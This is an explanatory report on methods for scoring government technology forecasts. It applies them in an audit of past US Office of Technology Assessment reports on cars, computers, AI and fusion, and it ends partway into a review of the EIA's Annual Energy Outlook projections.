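# How accurate have official technology assessments been? An audit of government and intergovernmental forecasts, with lessons for forecasting AI

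## What counts as an official forecast and how to score one

An official technology assessment is a study of a technology or a technical risk that a public body publishes to help governments decide what to do. Some of these bodies are statistical agencies, such as the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which projects American energy supply and demand. Some serve a legislature, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a watchdog that works for the US Congress. Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and defunded it in 1995, and GAO took up technology assessment in 2002, according to GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021). Others are health agencies, research ministries and intergovernmental organisations such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. "Official body" covers all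 of these and any expert panel that one of them appoints.

Governments rely on such documents because they have to commit money and write laws before they know how a technology will turn out. Members of Congress use GAO's assessments to direct research funding, draft legislation and shape national strategies. US law requires the EIA to report on energy every year, and its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) names federal, state and local governments, industry and trade associations among the users of its projections. In Britain, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) wrote its first general assessment of health threats, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), to help hospitals, local health directors, prisons and schools plan for emergencies.

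Much of the text in a typical assessment describes the present. But GAO's definition of technology assessment covers the "foreseen consequences" of an innovation as well as the present ones, so assessments also include statements about the future, often made in passing. Governments now assess artificial intelligence too, but most of what they have written about its future is too recent to judge. The older record on energy, disease, climate and computing is the nearest substitute.

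### Five kinds of statement

People use "forecast" loosely for at least five different things, and which criticisms of an official body are fair depends on which of them it published.

A forecast is a statement about a future state of the world that someone can later check. A projection is what a model gives if certain assumptions hold. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "what will happen" from "what would happen if". The IPCC's *Annex VII Glossary* similarly defines projections, unlike predictions, as depending on assumptions that may or may not come true. Energy agencies call their central projection the reference case, and usually build it on current law. The EIA's 2026 outlook has eleven cases, and the EIA now calls the first one listed the "Counterfactual Baseline", which is a candid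 name for a projection.

A scenario describes one of several possible futures. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* defines it as plausible and internally consistent, and as neither a prediction nor a forecast. Official bodies seldom attach probabilities to scenarios. A planning assumption is a figure that officials adopt so that everyone prepares for the same thing. The British version is the "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible form of a risk after planners have discarded the extremes. For a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) assumes that half the population falls ill, though the true share could be higher or lower. A preparedness rating scores how ready a country or institution is. It makes no explicit prediction, but it implies that high scorers will cope better.

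The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind | Invented example | What the body must state before anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "The country will have 40 gigawatts of solar panels at the end of 2030." | The quantity, the date, and whose count settles the matter |
| Projection | "If the subsidy lapses in 2027, as the law provides, the country will have 25 gigawatts at the end of 2030." | The same, plus the condition |
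| Scenario | "Solar reaches 60 gigawatts by 2030 in the fast scenario and 20 in the slow one." | The same, plus the conditions of each scenario and the chance that the truth falls between them |
| Planning assumption | "Hospitals should plan for an epidemic within five years that keeps 30% of staff at home for two weeks." | The severity, the period covered, and the chance of something at least that bad |
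| Preparedness rating | "Country A scores 82 out of 100 for epidemic readiness and country B scores 54." | The outcome that a high score should improve, the event that counts as a test, and a fair way to compare countries |

Resolution means deciding by a fixed rule whether a forecast came true. The rule is the item that official bodies most often leave out. Suppose a ministry forecasts "a working fusion power station by 2040". Readers would disagree about whether a reactor that ran for ten seconds in 2039 counted. A rule such as "has supplied the grid for thirty days, according to the regulator" would prevent that disagreement. The rule should also name a source of data. Statisticians revise old figures, so a projection's error can change years after the event, as it does in the EIA's own reviews. Sources can also be discontinued. Howerton and colleagues had to end their evaluation in March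 2023 because the official COVID-19 counts they relied on stopped.

Scenarios and planning assumptions need a different test, since missing them is not in itself a failure. For scenarios, a checker can see whether the actual value fell between the extremes, which Howerton and colleagues call bracketing. If one scenario assumed 70% vaccine coverage and another 80%, actual coverage of 76% counts as a success. The COVID-19 scenarios in their study bracketed the actual value for 14 of the 19 assumptions that could be tested. The test's weakness is that a wide enough range will bracket any value.

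The useful number in a planning assumption is its likelihood, if it has one. UKHSA scores the chance that its worst case will occur at least once in five years on a scale from 1 (under 0.2%) to 5 (over 25%). The UK government puts the unknown-pathogen pandemic in the 5–25% band. A single outcome, whether a pandemic or five years without one, could not show that band to be wrong. Twenty risks in the same band would provide a rough test, because between one and five of them should occur within five years.

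### Scoring numbers

The simplest score for a series of projections is the average absolute percentage difference. With P for each projected value, A for the actual value and n for the number of projections:

average absolute percentage difference = (100 / n) × Σ |P − A| / |A|

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) gives a worked example. If the actual value was 10 and three editions of the outlook projected 11, 12 and 13, the differences are 10%, 20% and 30%, and the average is 20%. The measure ignores whether a projection was too high or too low, so projections of 8 and 12 would also average 20%.

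Direction needs a number of its own, the share of projections that were too high:

share too high = 100 × (number of projections above the actual value) / n

If the projections are 11, 12 and 13 and the actual value is 10, the share that were too high is 100%. A body with no bias, meaning no tendency to err one way, should come out near 50% over a long enough run, but it is hard to say how long that run must be. For example, 15 of 20 projections (75%) could be too high because of a single unforeseen recession if all 20 were projections of the same year from successive editions. The EIA itself warns that a lopsided share is only a sign of bias until someone runs a formal test.

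Both measures should be reported with the forecast's horizon, the time between when it was made and the date it covers. A 20% error is poor in most fields for a forecast one year ahead, but may be excellent for one twenty years ahead.

Percentages have a worse problem, which is that they explode when the actual value is close to zero. Take a country that projects its net imports of oil and misses by 10 units in each of three years:

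| Year | Projected | Actual | Miss | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 500% |

The average is 192%, and nearly all of it comes from the last row, where the forecasters did no worse than before. If actual imports had been exactly zero, the formula would have divided by zero and given no answer. Actual values near zero also distort the EIA's error table, which shows an average difference of 487.5% for net petroleum imports, a quantity that passed through zero as the United States became a net exporter. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that some software silently drops years with an actual value of zero. One remedy is to divide the sum of the misses by the sum of the actual values, a measure known as WAPE. In the example that is 30 / 62, or 48%.

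When a quantity cannot fall below zero, a projection that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, but the error of one that is too high has no limit. A projection ten times too high has an error of 900%, while one ten times too low has an error of only 90%. Percentage errors therefore make a body that underestimates something growing fast look more accurate than it was, which matters a good deal for new technologies. The logarithm of the ratio P / A is equally large, in absolute value, for both errors. The EIA uses logarithms to measure the spread of its price errors, which are lopsided for a similar reason.

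### Scoring probabilities

When a body gives a probability that something will happen, the usual measure is the Brier score. With p for the stated probability and o for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not):

Brier score = (1 / n) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose an agency gave 90% and 60% to two events that happened, and 70% and 20% to two that did not. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.16, 0.49 and 0.04, and their average is 0.175. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

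The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015, *Forecaster's Dilemma*). An official who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.21 (a 70% chance of 0.09 and a 30% chance of 0.49). Rounding up to certainty to sound decisive would worsen the expected score to 0.30.

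Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. An auditor measures it by grouping forecasts by stated probability and counting how many events in each group happened. If 2 of the 20 events that an agency rated at 10% happened, that group is perfectly calibrated. If 10 of the 20 that it rated at 70% happened, the agency looks overconfident. But a group this small can mislead, because if each event really had a 70% chance, 10 or fewer would still happen about one time in twenty.

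The same idea works for ranges, so 95% ranges should contain the truth in about 95 cases out of 100. For weekly COVID-19 cases, Howerton and colleagues found that the typical single model's 95% ranges contained the truth only 40% of the time. Pooling the models raised this to 79%, still below 95%.

Good calibration alone is cheap. If floods come in three years out of ten, an agency that announces a 30% chance of flood every January will be perfectly calibrated and of no help to anyone choosing when to raise the sea wall. Hence the last measure, skill, which asks whether a forecast beat a baseline forecast, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues":

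skill = 1 − (score of the forecast / score of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast that only matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. The agency with the Brier score of 0.175 has a skill of 0.30 relative to the person who always said 50%.

A forecast's skill score depends heavily on the baseline. Say a country has 10 gigawatts of wind power, its energy ministry forecasts 14 for five years later, and the true figure turns out to be 20. The ministry missed by 6 and "no change" would have missed by 10, so the ministry's skill is 0.4. But if extending the recent trend would have given 16, a miss of 4, the ministry's skill against that baseline is −0.5, meaning the trend was more accurate. "No change" is too easy a baseline for anything that grows steadily. The COVID-19 projections in Howerton and colleagues' study beat a "no change"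 rule by 46% for cases, but their penalty was about 50% larger than that of forecasts made four weeks ahead, which had fresher data. The IPCC glossary recommends using a suite of measures, because no single one captures everything about a forecast's quality.

### Checking a projection twice

A projection can miss because the model was bad or because its assumptions did not come true. Scoring it twice, once as published and once with the actual inputs, helps separate the two causes.

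Suppose a ministry's model starts electricity demand at 100 and adds one unit for every 1% of economic growth. The ministry assumes 30% growth over ten years, so it projects demand of 130. Actual demand turns out to be 112, a raw error of 18. But the economy grew by only 10%. With that figure, the model gives 110, which is only 2 too low, so the overestimate came from the growth assumption rather than the model.

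A forecast can also be close for the wrong reasons. The ministry assumes 10% growth and projects demand of 110, and actual demand is 112. But the economy grew by 30%, for which the model would have projected 130. Two large errors, one in the growth assumption and one in the model, almost cancelled out. The model would have passed a check of the published number alone, and it would probably have failed badly the next time.

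The cleanest way to do the second scoring is to run the old model again. Where that is impossible, a checker can compare how strongly the outcome responded to the input in the model and in reality. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) did this for global warming, and the number of projections consistent with observations rose from 10 of 17 to 14. If the body published several scenarios, the checker can instead pick the one closest to what happened. Howerton and colleagues did this after excluding every week after an unanticipated variant became dominant. If the models were sound, the scenarios nearest to reality should have scored best. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons, and Howerton and colleagues take the other 18 as a sign that the projections were sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

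The second score is open to abuse because almost any failed projection can be excused by blaming its inputs. A planner who built power stations for a demand of 130 is no better off for learning that the model was sound. Some assumptions are also wrong in a predictable direction. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) explains that the agency's reference case assumed tax credits for wind and solar power would expire on schedule, but they were repeatedly extended, so its projections of renewable energy were too low. An assumption that fails the same way for years is a defect in the forecast, whatever the document is called. Users need the raw score to judge how far they could have relied on the number, and modellers need the corrected score to find what to repair, so a fair audit reports both. If a body never published its inputs, only the raw score can be calculated.

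Warnings are hard to score because they can change the outcome they project. For example, a health agency might project 100,000 deaths if nobody acts. If people then act and 5,000 die, the projection's condition was not met, so the difference between the two numbers is almost no evidence of how accurate the model was.

### Verdicts on statements in words

Many official statements contain no number, and five verdicts are enough to score them. An invented example, dated 2005, is "By 2020 most hospitals will use computers to read X-rays, and waiting times will fall."

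- Right: everything in the statement had happened by its date, in the sense the words carried when the body published them. More than half of hospitals did so by 2020, and waits were shorter.
- Partly right: some of it came true and some did not, or it came true late or on a clearly smaller scale. Most hospitals used the software, but waits grew.
- Wrong: the date passed and the thing had not happened, or the opposite had.
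- Too early to say: the date still lies ahead and the matter is open.
- Cannot be checked: the statement lacks a date, a measurable event or a definite claim. "Computers may come to play a significant role in hospitals" belongs here.

Some governments have put hundreds of such statements to experts in a Delphi survey, which asks the same questions at least twice and shows the experts the group's earlier answers. These surveys are scored by the realisation rate, the share of predicted technologies that judges later find to exist, fully or partly. If 25 of 100 technologies exist fully and 40 partly, the rate is 65%, but only 25% if partial realisation doesn't count, so a rate is hard to interpret without the split between full and partial.

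These bodies publish very different things, so to compare them it helps to record the same five facts about each: the type of statement, the time span, the size of the error, its direction, and whether the body checked its own accuracy.

### Hindsight and famous failures

Vague forecasts are easy to reinterpret once the outcome is known. If an official body had written in 1990 that computer networks "could have major effects on retail trade", the sentence would look prophetic now, but nobody would have marked it wrong if online shopping had failed. Hindsight can also make a cautious forecast look foolish after a disaster that the forecasters had no means of foreseeing. The only protection is to decide what the words meant, and what would have counted against them, before looking at the result. Forecasting bodies can do part of this themselves. UKHSA uses a standard "probability yardstick"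 from the British intelligence profession to turn analysts' judgements into probability scores. A bare "could" doesn't correspond to a probability on any such scale, so it should be scored "cannot be checked", even if the predicted effects occurred.

The other mistake is to start with the famous failures, because that leaves out the times when forecasters were right. Lerch and colleagues give the example of the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning, but no court examines the times when scientists gave no warning and no earthquake came. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

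Lerch and colleagues show with a simulation that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can make the worst forecaster look best. They generated 10,000 outcomes, each made of a part that a good forecaster could know and a larger part that was pure chance. One forecaster knew the knowable part and reported it. Another always gave the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", knew as much as the first but added 2.5 to every forecast, a huge exaggeration on this scale. Over all the outcomes, their average misses were 0.64, 0.80 and 2.51 respectively, so the extremist did by far the worst. They then kept only the highest 5% of outcomes. On these, the average misses were 1.35, 2.04 and 1.16, so the extremist did best.

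A forecaster who is judged only after catastrophes has a reason to predict catastrophe all the time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by what was forecast, never by what happened, and then averaging the outcomes in each group. For official bodies, that means including every edition of an outlook or every question in a survey, even the dull ones. This is hard to do for outbreaks, because agencies publish most of their estimates of deaths after an epidemic has begun, and people remember the estimates that proved far too high or far too low. A list drawn from memory will therefore make health agencies look less accurate than they are.

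## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) because its members no longer wanted to rely on the executive branch for technical information. Most proposals for new technology came from federal agencies, which also supplied the expert witnesses. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

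The office's founding law required it to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, which in effect meant forecasting. Kunkle, in *Office of Technology Assessment*, also treats the office as an experiment in giving a government foresight. Over 23 years the staff produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, on a budget that peaked at $21.3 million in 1995.

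### How the office made a report

Only a committee chair, the office's governing board or its director could request a study. The board had twelve voting members, six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties. According to *The OTA Legacy*, an archive the staff published when the office closed, the staff first checked whether interest in a request was broad and bipartisan. The director then submitted a proposal to the board, which decided whether to go ahead.

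The staff then recruited an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times during the study. The staff also hired contractors, ran workshops and visited sites. Outside experts reviewed the draft, the director approved it, and the board authorised its release. The process took one to two years. The office had about 200 staff, and 58% of its researchers held doctorates. About 40% of the researchers were hired temporarily for a particular study, and nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in panels and workshops.

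The office's staff sought out a wide range of views and did not try to make panel members agree. Its designers wanted it to inform Congress without recommending a policy. A typical report therefore set out several options with the benefits and drawbacks of each, and often gave both opinions where experts disagreed. The reports contain forecasts, but these appear in subordinate clauses and tables of scenarios, usually with a condition attached.

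### Why Congress closed it

Both supporters and critics of the office complained that it was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that too many reports arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. Defenders replied that the staff also gave briefings, testimony and interim papers while a study was under way. Rush Holt, a member of the House, added in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful. That may be true, but it doesn't show that they were finished in time for the votes they were meant to inform.

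The charge of bias did more damage. In a 1980 book the journalist Donald Lambro accused the office of producing studies that matched the views of Senator Edward Kennedy. The biggest quarrel was over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the office's staff of putting discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. It also cited experts from the missile-defence programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who doubted the technical accuracy of the office's study of the plan. Three analysts had reviewed the study at the request of the office's director, and they commended it and told him not to withdraw it, but Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence. Yet the same Heritage paper praised the office's quality control as no less careful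 than that of Congress's auditors.

Another defence was that the minority party would have distrusted the office whatever it published, because the other party had dominated Congress for most of the office's life. This is plausible, but it would also be a convenient defence of a biased office.

Republicans took control of Congress in 1995 and set out to shrink the government. The argument that prevailed against the office was that it duplicated other bodies' work. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of the office's budget, argued that the Congressional Research Service, GAO and the National Academies could do the same work, though he admitted that the office had "done a good job". Senator Daniel Inouye answered that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving most of the analysts into the Congressional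 Research Service and cutting the budget by about a third, to $15 million, but the final law did not include this. The office closed on 29 September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still legally exists, without money or staff.

### An audit that nobody did

Neither side in that fight seems to have counted how often the office was right, and no published audit of its accuracy appears to exist. The Congressional Research Service's history covers complaints about cost, speed, objectivity and public participation, but includes no tally of forecasts. *The congressional office of technology assessment* (Hill, 2002) looks back at what Congress contributed to the office's method, not at its accuracy. The 1972 act lists the office's functions, and checking old assessments is not one of them.

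A small audit is still possible, using fifteen statements from four pieces of work: a 1982 report on cars and synthetic fuels, a 1985 report on research in information technology, a 1987 report on fusion energy, and the missile-defence study that caused the quarrel. The statements cover different subjects and kinds of claim. Fame was a factor only in choosing the missile-defence study. Each statement receives one of the five verdicts defined earlier.

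### Cars and oil in 1982

In 1981 the United States imported 5.4 million barrels of oil a day, about a third of what it used. Congress had to decide whether to tighten fuel-economy rules for cars after 1985 and whether to keep subsidising synthetic liquid fuels made from coal, shale or plants. The office compared these options in *Increased Automobile Fuel Efficiency and Synthetic Fuels* (1982).

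Its *Executive Summary* projects the average fuel economy of new cars in miles per gallon (mpg), and these projections are the easiest numbers in the sample to check. The table compares the office's middle case, a moderate shift to smaller cars, with the actual figures from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Figure 12 New Passenger Car and Light Truck Fuel Economy Averages* (2011).

| Model year | Projected range (mpg) | Actual (mpg) | Error of the lowest projection |
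|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30–34 | 27.6 | 9% too high |
| 1990 | 38–48 | 28.0 | 36% too high |
| 1995 | 43–59 | 28.6 | 50% too high |
| 2000 | 51–70 | 28.5 | 79% too high |

Even the bottom of each range was too high, by 43% on average. The office published twelve ranges, covering three mixes of car sizes, and the actual figure fell below all of them. A forecast of no change would have been much better. New cars averaged 25 mpg in 1981, and assuming they would stay there would have given an average error of 11%, which gives the office's low projections a skill of about −2.9. Federal rules already required 27.5 mpg by 1985, and assuming that carmakers would meet that figure and then stop would have been more accurate still, with an error of about 2%.

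The office called the low figures modest in technical terms but dependent on a favourable market, and it acknowledged in one sentence that weak demand could leave new cars at "40 mpg or less by 2000". Demand was weak. In a later energy report, the office noted that gasoline had become cheaper in real terms than it had been some twenty years earlier. DieselNet's *USA*, a guide to American vehicle standards, describes the fuel economy rules as almost unchanged from 1985 to 2011. The office thought carmakers could probably reach 60 mpg by the mid-1990s without making cars smaller, but neither the market nor the rules pushed them to try, so the engineering half of the forecast was never tested.

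That only partly excuses the office, because it also predicted that gains in fuel economy would continue, "driven by market demand and foreign competition". The gains stopped almost as soon as the legal standard stopped rising. This mistaken prediction was probably the most important sentence in the report for a Congress deciding whether it needed a tougher standard.

The office was far more guarded about synthetic fuels. It put production from coal and shale at 0.3 to 0.7 million barrels a day "at best" by 1990, and at 1 to 5 million by 2000. It said huge construction costs, unproven plants and uncertain oil prices would hold investors back. If Congress withdrew the help it gave builders through the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a public body that guaranteed their loans, the office thought even 0.3 million barrels a day unlikely by 1990 unless oil prices rose much faster than expected. Oil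 prices collapsed in 1986, Congress shut the corporation the same year, and production remained very low.

The remaining oil statements have mixed results. The office expected domestic production to fall from 10.2 million barrels a day in 1980 to 7 million or less in 2000, and it fell to about 7.7 million. The office also said that if efforts to replace imports were only partly successful, and the market did not replace them instead, the country could "expect to import 4 to 5" million barrels a day "or more" by 2000. Net imports that year were about 10.4 million. The words "or more" keep the statement from being false, but a reader who planned for 5 million would have underestimated imports by about half. The office considered it improbable that electric cars would make up a fifth of the fleet "within the next several decades". More than forty years later, they are only a few per cent of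 the cars on American roads.

### Computers and artificial intelligence in 1985

The office's 1985 report on information technology covered computer design, software engineering, fibre optics and artificial intelligence. Its *Introduction and Summary* confidently forecast that a transatlantic optical cable would be laid in the late 1980s, and that by the end of the decade the telephone system would use fibre heavily at nearly every stage, from networks inside buildings to long-distance lines. The cable opened in December 1988. Long-distance companies switched to fibre, but most homes kept copper wires for many more years.

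For supercomputers, the office mostly repeated the manufacturers' own schedules in *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*, a chapter of the same report. Cray, the leading American maker, planned to introduce its Cray-2 in 1985 and its Cray-3 in 1986. The Cray-2 came out on time, but the Cray-3's designers delivered only one machine, in 1993.

The chapter on artificial intelligence (AI) was written during a boom in the field. Companies were selling the first real products to come out of about 25 years of research. The most talked-about were expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's judgement. To build one, an interviewer questioned a specialist at length and turned the answers into "if this, then do that" rules. The program combined these rules with a store of facts about the subject. A diagnostic program, for example, worked through its rules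 until it reached a likely illness.

The office explained clearly when expert systems worked. Recognised experts had to be able to do the job in a few minutes to a few hours and teach it to a beginner, and the job had to need no common sense. The program could have at most about 2,000 rules, because the computers of the day would take too long to run more. It was useless outside its narrow subject, even in closely related fields, and did badly whenever an essential fact was missing.

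The limit on size came from what researchers called the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of routes it might have to search to find a given fact grows exponentially, so a program that works well on a small, tidy problem can become very slow on a realistic one. The office said this was why waves of optimism about electronic brains had "ebbed in the face of a common problem". It gave machine vision as another example. A robot cart at Stanford University moved at three to five metres an hour, analysing one picture for every metre, on a computer that performed a million instructions a second. To move at walking pace, it would have needed a computer up to ten thousand times faster, which might have required a roomful of cooling equipment.

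The office expected expert systems to advance incrementally over the following decade and thought that only fundamental breakthroughs would make them much more useful. That is a fair description of the next ten years. On the wider prospects for AI, it reported a disagreement among experts without taking a side. Some saw expert systems as a small, profitable niche in a slow-moving field, while others thought they showed how most computing would be done within a decade. The first group was right, but that doesn't count as a correct forecast by the office.

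It was similarly careful about the large government programmes of the day. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, planned to spend $600 million over five years on autonomous vehicles, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and software to help commanders manage battles, with major demonstrations within ten years. The office objected that the moon landing had mainly been an engineering problem, whereas this plan needed scientific breakthroughs, and nobody could predict what they would be or when they would come. The army had no driverless vehicles in service when the ten years were up. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed at a computer that could reason somewhat as people do, and the office thought it "unlikely to succeed in all of its objectives". The project ended in 1992 without such a machine. (Britain launched its own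 programme in 1983, a decade after an unfavourable government report had led it to cut back AI research.)

The chapter's only large numbers came from two market-research firms, which expected sales of AI products to grow from about $70 million in 1983 to between $2.5 billion and $8.5 billion by the early 1990s. In a footnote to the 1983 spending total, the office warned that the total used a definition of AI so broad that many experts would reject it. So there is no rule for deciding whether the forecast came true, because one analyst could count every industrial camera with a pattern-matching chip while another could count almost nothing.

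Two more statements in the summary look impressive now. The first is that few computer scientists doubted that "sometime in the next century" computers would behave in ways that people of 1985 would call intelligent. They plainly do, but the forecast had until 2100 to come true, so it was unlikely to be wrong. The second is a warning that funders "could" suddenly withdraw their money if they expected quick results and did not get them. Companies and government funders did lose interest at the end of the 1980s, but the warning still counts as "cannot be checked" because it said only that this could happen.

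The office did not foresee how researchers would overcome these obstacles. Its page on machine learning described learning as a program revising its own hand-written rules, which the office considered beyond the techniques of the time. The systems that eventually succeeded learned from huge amounts of data instead. The office did correctly expect cheap memory and specialised chips working in parallel to remove some of the obstacles.

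### Fusion and missile defence

Nuclear fusion had received research funding for more than three decades when the Office of Technology Assessment published *Starpower* (1987). According to The Scientist's report on the hearing that followed, *Solitary Fusion Effort Too Costly, U.S. Told*, the office said the United States would have to either spend considerably more than its current $340 million a year to reach its goals alone or collaborate much more closely with Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union. One goal under discussion was to design a commercial reactor early in the twenty-first century. Congress cut the fusion budget in the 1990s, the country joined an international project to build an experimental reactor, and no commercial fusion plant existed by 2020. The office was right, but this is a weak test of its judgement because the programme might have missed its goals even with twice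 the money.

Missile defence is harder to judge. In 2016 Holt defended the study by saying that its writers could see the technology would not work as its backers claimed, and had said so. Nobody ever built the shield that Reagan described, so if the claim is that it would not have stopped the missiles, it cannot be checked. Supporters of the study can treat the abandoned plan as proof, while critics can blame politics and money.

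### The verdicts

| Report | Statement | Condition | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | New cars reach at least 38 mpg in 1990 and 51 mpg in 2000 | Strong demand for fuel economy (not met) | 28.0 and 28.5 mpg | Wrong |
| 1982 | Synthetic fuel from coal and shale stays under 0.3 million barrels a day in 1990 | No federal help, no surge in oil prices (met) | A trickle | Right |
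| 1982 | Electric cars do not reach a fifth of the fleet for several decades | None | A few per cent after four decades | Right |
| 1982 | Oil imports of 4–5 million barrels a day "or more" in 2000 | Only partial success in replacing oil (met) | About 10.4 million | Partly right |
| 1982 | Domestic oil output falls to 7 million barrels a day or less by 2000 | None | About 7.7 million | Partly right |
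| 1985 | Transatlantic optical cable in the late 1980s | None | Opened December 1988 | Right |
| 1985 | Heavy use of fibre at nearly every stage of the telephone system by 1990 | None | Long-distance lines yes, most homes no | Partly right |
| 1985 | Cray-2 in 1985 and Cray-3 in 1986 | Makers' schedules | 1985 and 1993 | Partly right |
| 1985 | Only incremental gains in expert systems for a decade | No fundamental breakthrough (met) | They stayed narrow | Right |
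| 1985 | Japan's Fifth Generation project will probably miss some of its goals | None | Ended without its reasoning machine | Right |
| 1985 | "Intelligent" computer behaviour some time in the 21st century | None | Happened by the 2020s | Right |
| 1985 | AI market of $2.5–8.5 billion by the early 1990s | Outside firms' figures | No agreed definition of the market | Cannot be checked |
| 1985 | Disappointment "could" cause a sudden loss of AI funding | High expectations not met (met) | Funding fell in the late 1980s | Cannot be checked |
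| 1987 | US cannot reach its fusion goals alone on about $340 million a year | No large increase (met) | Goals not reached | Right |
| 1984 | Missile shield will not work as claimed | Someone builds it (not met) | Nobody built it | Cannot be checked |

Seven of the statements were right, four were partly right, one was wrong and three cannot be checked. Five of the twelve scorable statements predicted that something would not work as promised or would not happen soon: synthetic fuel without subsidies, electric cars, expert systems, the Fifth Generation project and fusion on a small budget. All five were right. The other seven gave a date or a quantity for something that would happen. Only two of those were fully right, and one of the two allowed a whole century for its prediction to come true.

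If the seven "right" verdicts had fallen among the twelve statements at random, all five doubts would have been right only about 3% of the time. That figure is weak evidence, because a body whose doubts were justified just 55% of the time would still get five out of five about once in twenty tries. The statements are also not independent, since the fall in oil prices made the office right about synthetic fuels but wrong about cars and imports. The sample covers only four of some 750 publications, and a different scorer using different reports might well find a different pattern.

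The office's five correct doubts may not have taken any skill. Most ambitious technologies arrive late or not at all, so answering "no" to every proposal would have got these five right too. But it would have been wrong about fibre optics, which the office backed, broadly correctly. This is some evidence that its analysts could tell which technologies were ready. They seem to have been good at spotting unsolved technical problems. They were worse at predicting dates and quantities, which depend on what buyers, oil markets and Congress do.

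The office's statements were mostly conditional projections and qualitative judgements, with a few firm forecasts. They looked one to about eighteen years ahead, except for the remarks about electric cars and intelligent machines. The largest error was in fuel economy, where the lowest projections were 43% too high on average. The estimate of domestic oil production was about 9% too low. When the office was wrong about a technology, it had usually expected people to build or buy it sooner than they did. There is no sign that the office ever checked its own accuracy, and after 1995 it had no staff left to do so.

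## The US Annual Energy Outlook

The Energy Information Administration has issued its *Annual Energy Outlook* almost every year since the early 1980s, projecting US energy production, consumption and prices over roughly the next two decades. Unlike the Office of Technology Assessment, which left no record of its own errors, the agency occasionally publishes a retrospective comparing its old projections with the actual figures. By law, no other government official has to approve its numbers.

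### How the agency builds its central case

EIA produces the projections with the National Energy Modeling System, a group of linked computer models. Some simulate the supply of a fuel, some simulate power stations and refineries, and others simulate the homes, factories and vehicles that use the energy. The models exchange prices and quantities, so higher gas prices in the simulation lead to fewer new gas plants and lower demand for electricity. EIA also runs the energy results through a model of the whole economy, which it buys from the data company S&P Global, and repeats the exchange until the results converge, as the 2026 outlook explains. The economic growth projections come mostly from that model. EIA's analysts project world oil prices separately and use them as an input.

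The reference case, the outlook's central projection, assumes that rules and taxes in force at a cutoff date last for the whole period. Tax credits expire on schedule, even if Congress has renewed them several times before. The cutoff for the 2026 outlook was December 2025. EIA's *Summary of Legislation and Regulations Included in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) lists the resulting assumptions. The reference case keeps the 2024 limits on carbon dioxide from power plants because the government had proposed repealing them but had not finished doing so. Wind and solar plants must be running by the end of 2027 to earn their tax credits, because a 2025 law brought the deadline forward.

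Applying the rule requires judgement. Fuel-economy standards for cars are still law, but Congress cut the fine for breaking them to zero, so the agency modelled them as unenforced. It left out presidential orders on nuclear power and coal because they were too vague to model, but it pushed back the deadlines in states' offshore wind laws to account for another presidential order.

EIA defends frozen policy by comparing the central case to a control group, using the phrase "experimental control" in its *Case Descriptions*. To learn what a new law would do, Congress needs a picture of the country without it. The assumption also spares civil servants from guessing which bills will pass, which would be awkward for an agency that both parties have to trust. But a utility deciding whether to build a gas plant needs to know how much wind power there will be, and an outlook that assumes Congress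 never acts again is poorly suited to that. The law requires the outlook to include "trends and forecasts under various assumptions", but the agency reserves the word "forecast" for a monthly bulletin that looks two years ahead and treats everything in the annual outlook as a projection.

### What the 2022 audit found

In September 2022 EIA compared the reference case of every outlook since 1994 with actual figures up to 2021. In 20 of the 31 comparisons, the projections were too high more often than too low. The electricity generation rows in this selection start with the 2007 edition because wind and solar were negligible before then.

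| Quantity | Average absolute percentage difference | Share of projections too high |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63.2% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 70.5% |
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81.3% |
| Energy used per dollar of GDP | 11.7% | 96.2% |
| Natural gas generation | 19.8% | 8.1% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Price of imported crude oil | 45.6% | 32.8% |
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 19.9% |
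| Coal generation | 48.8% | 97.8% |
| Net petroleum imports | 487.5% | 73.5% |

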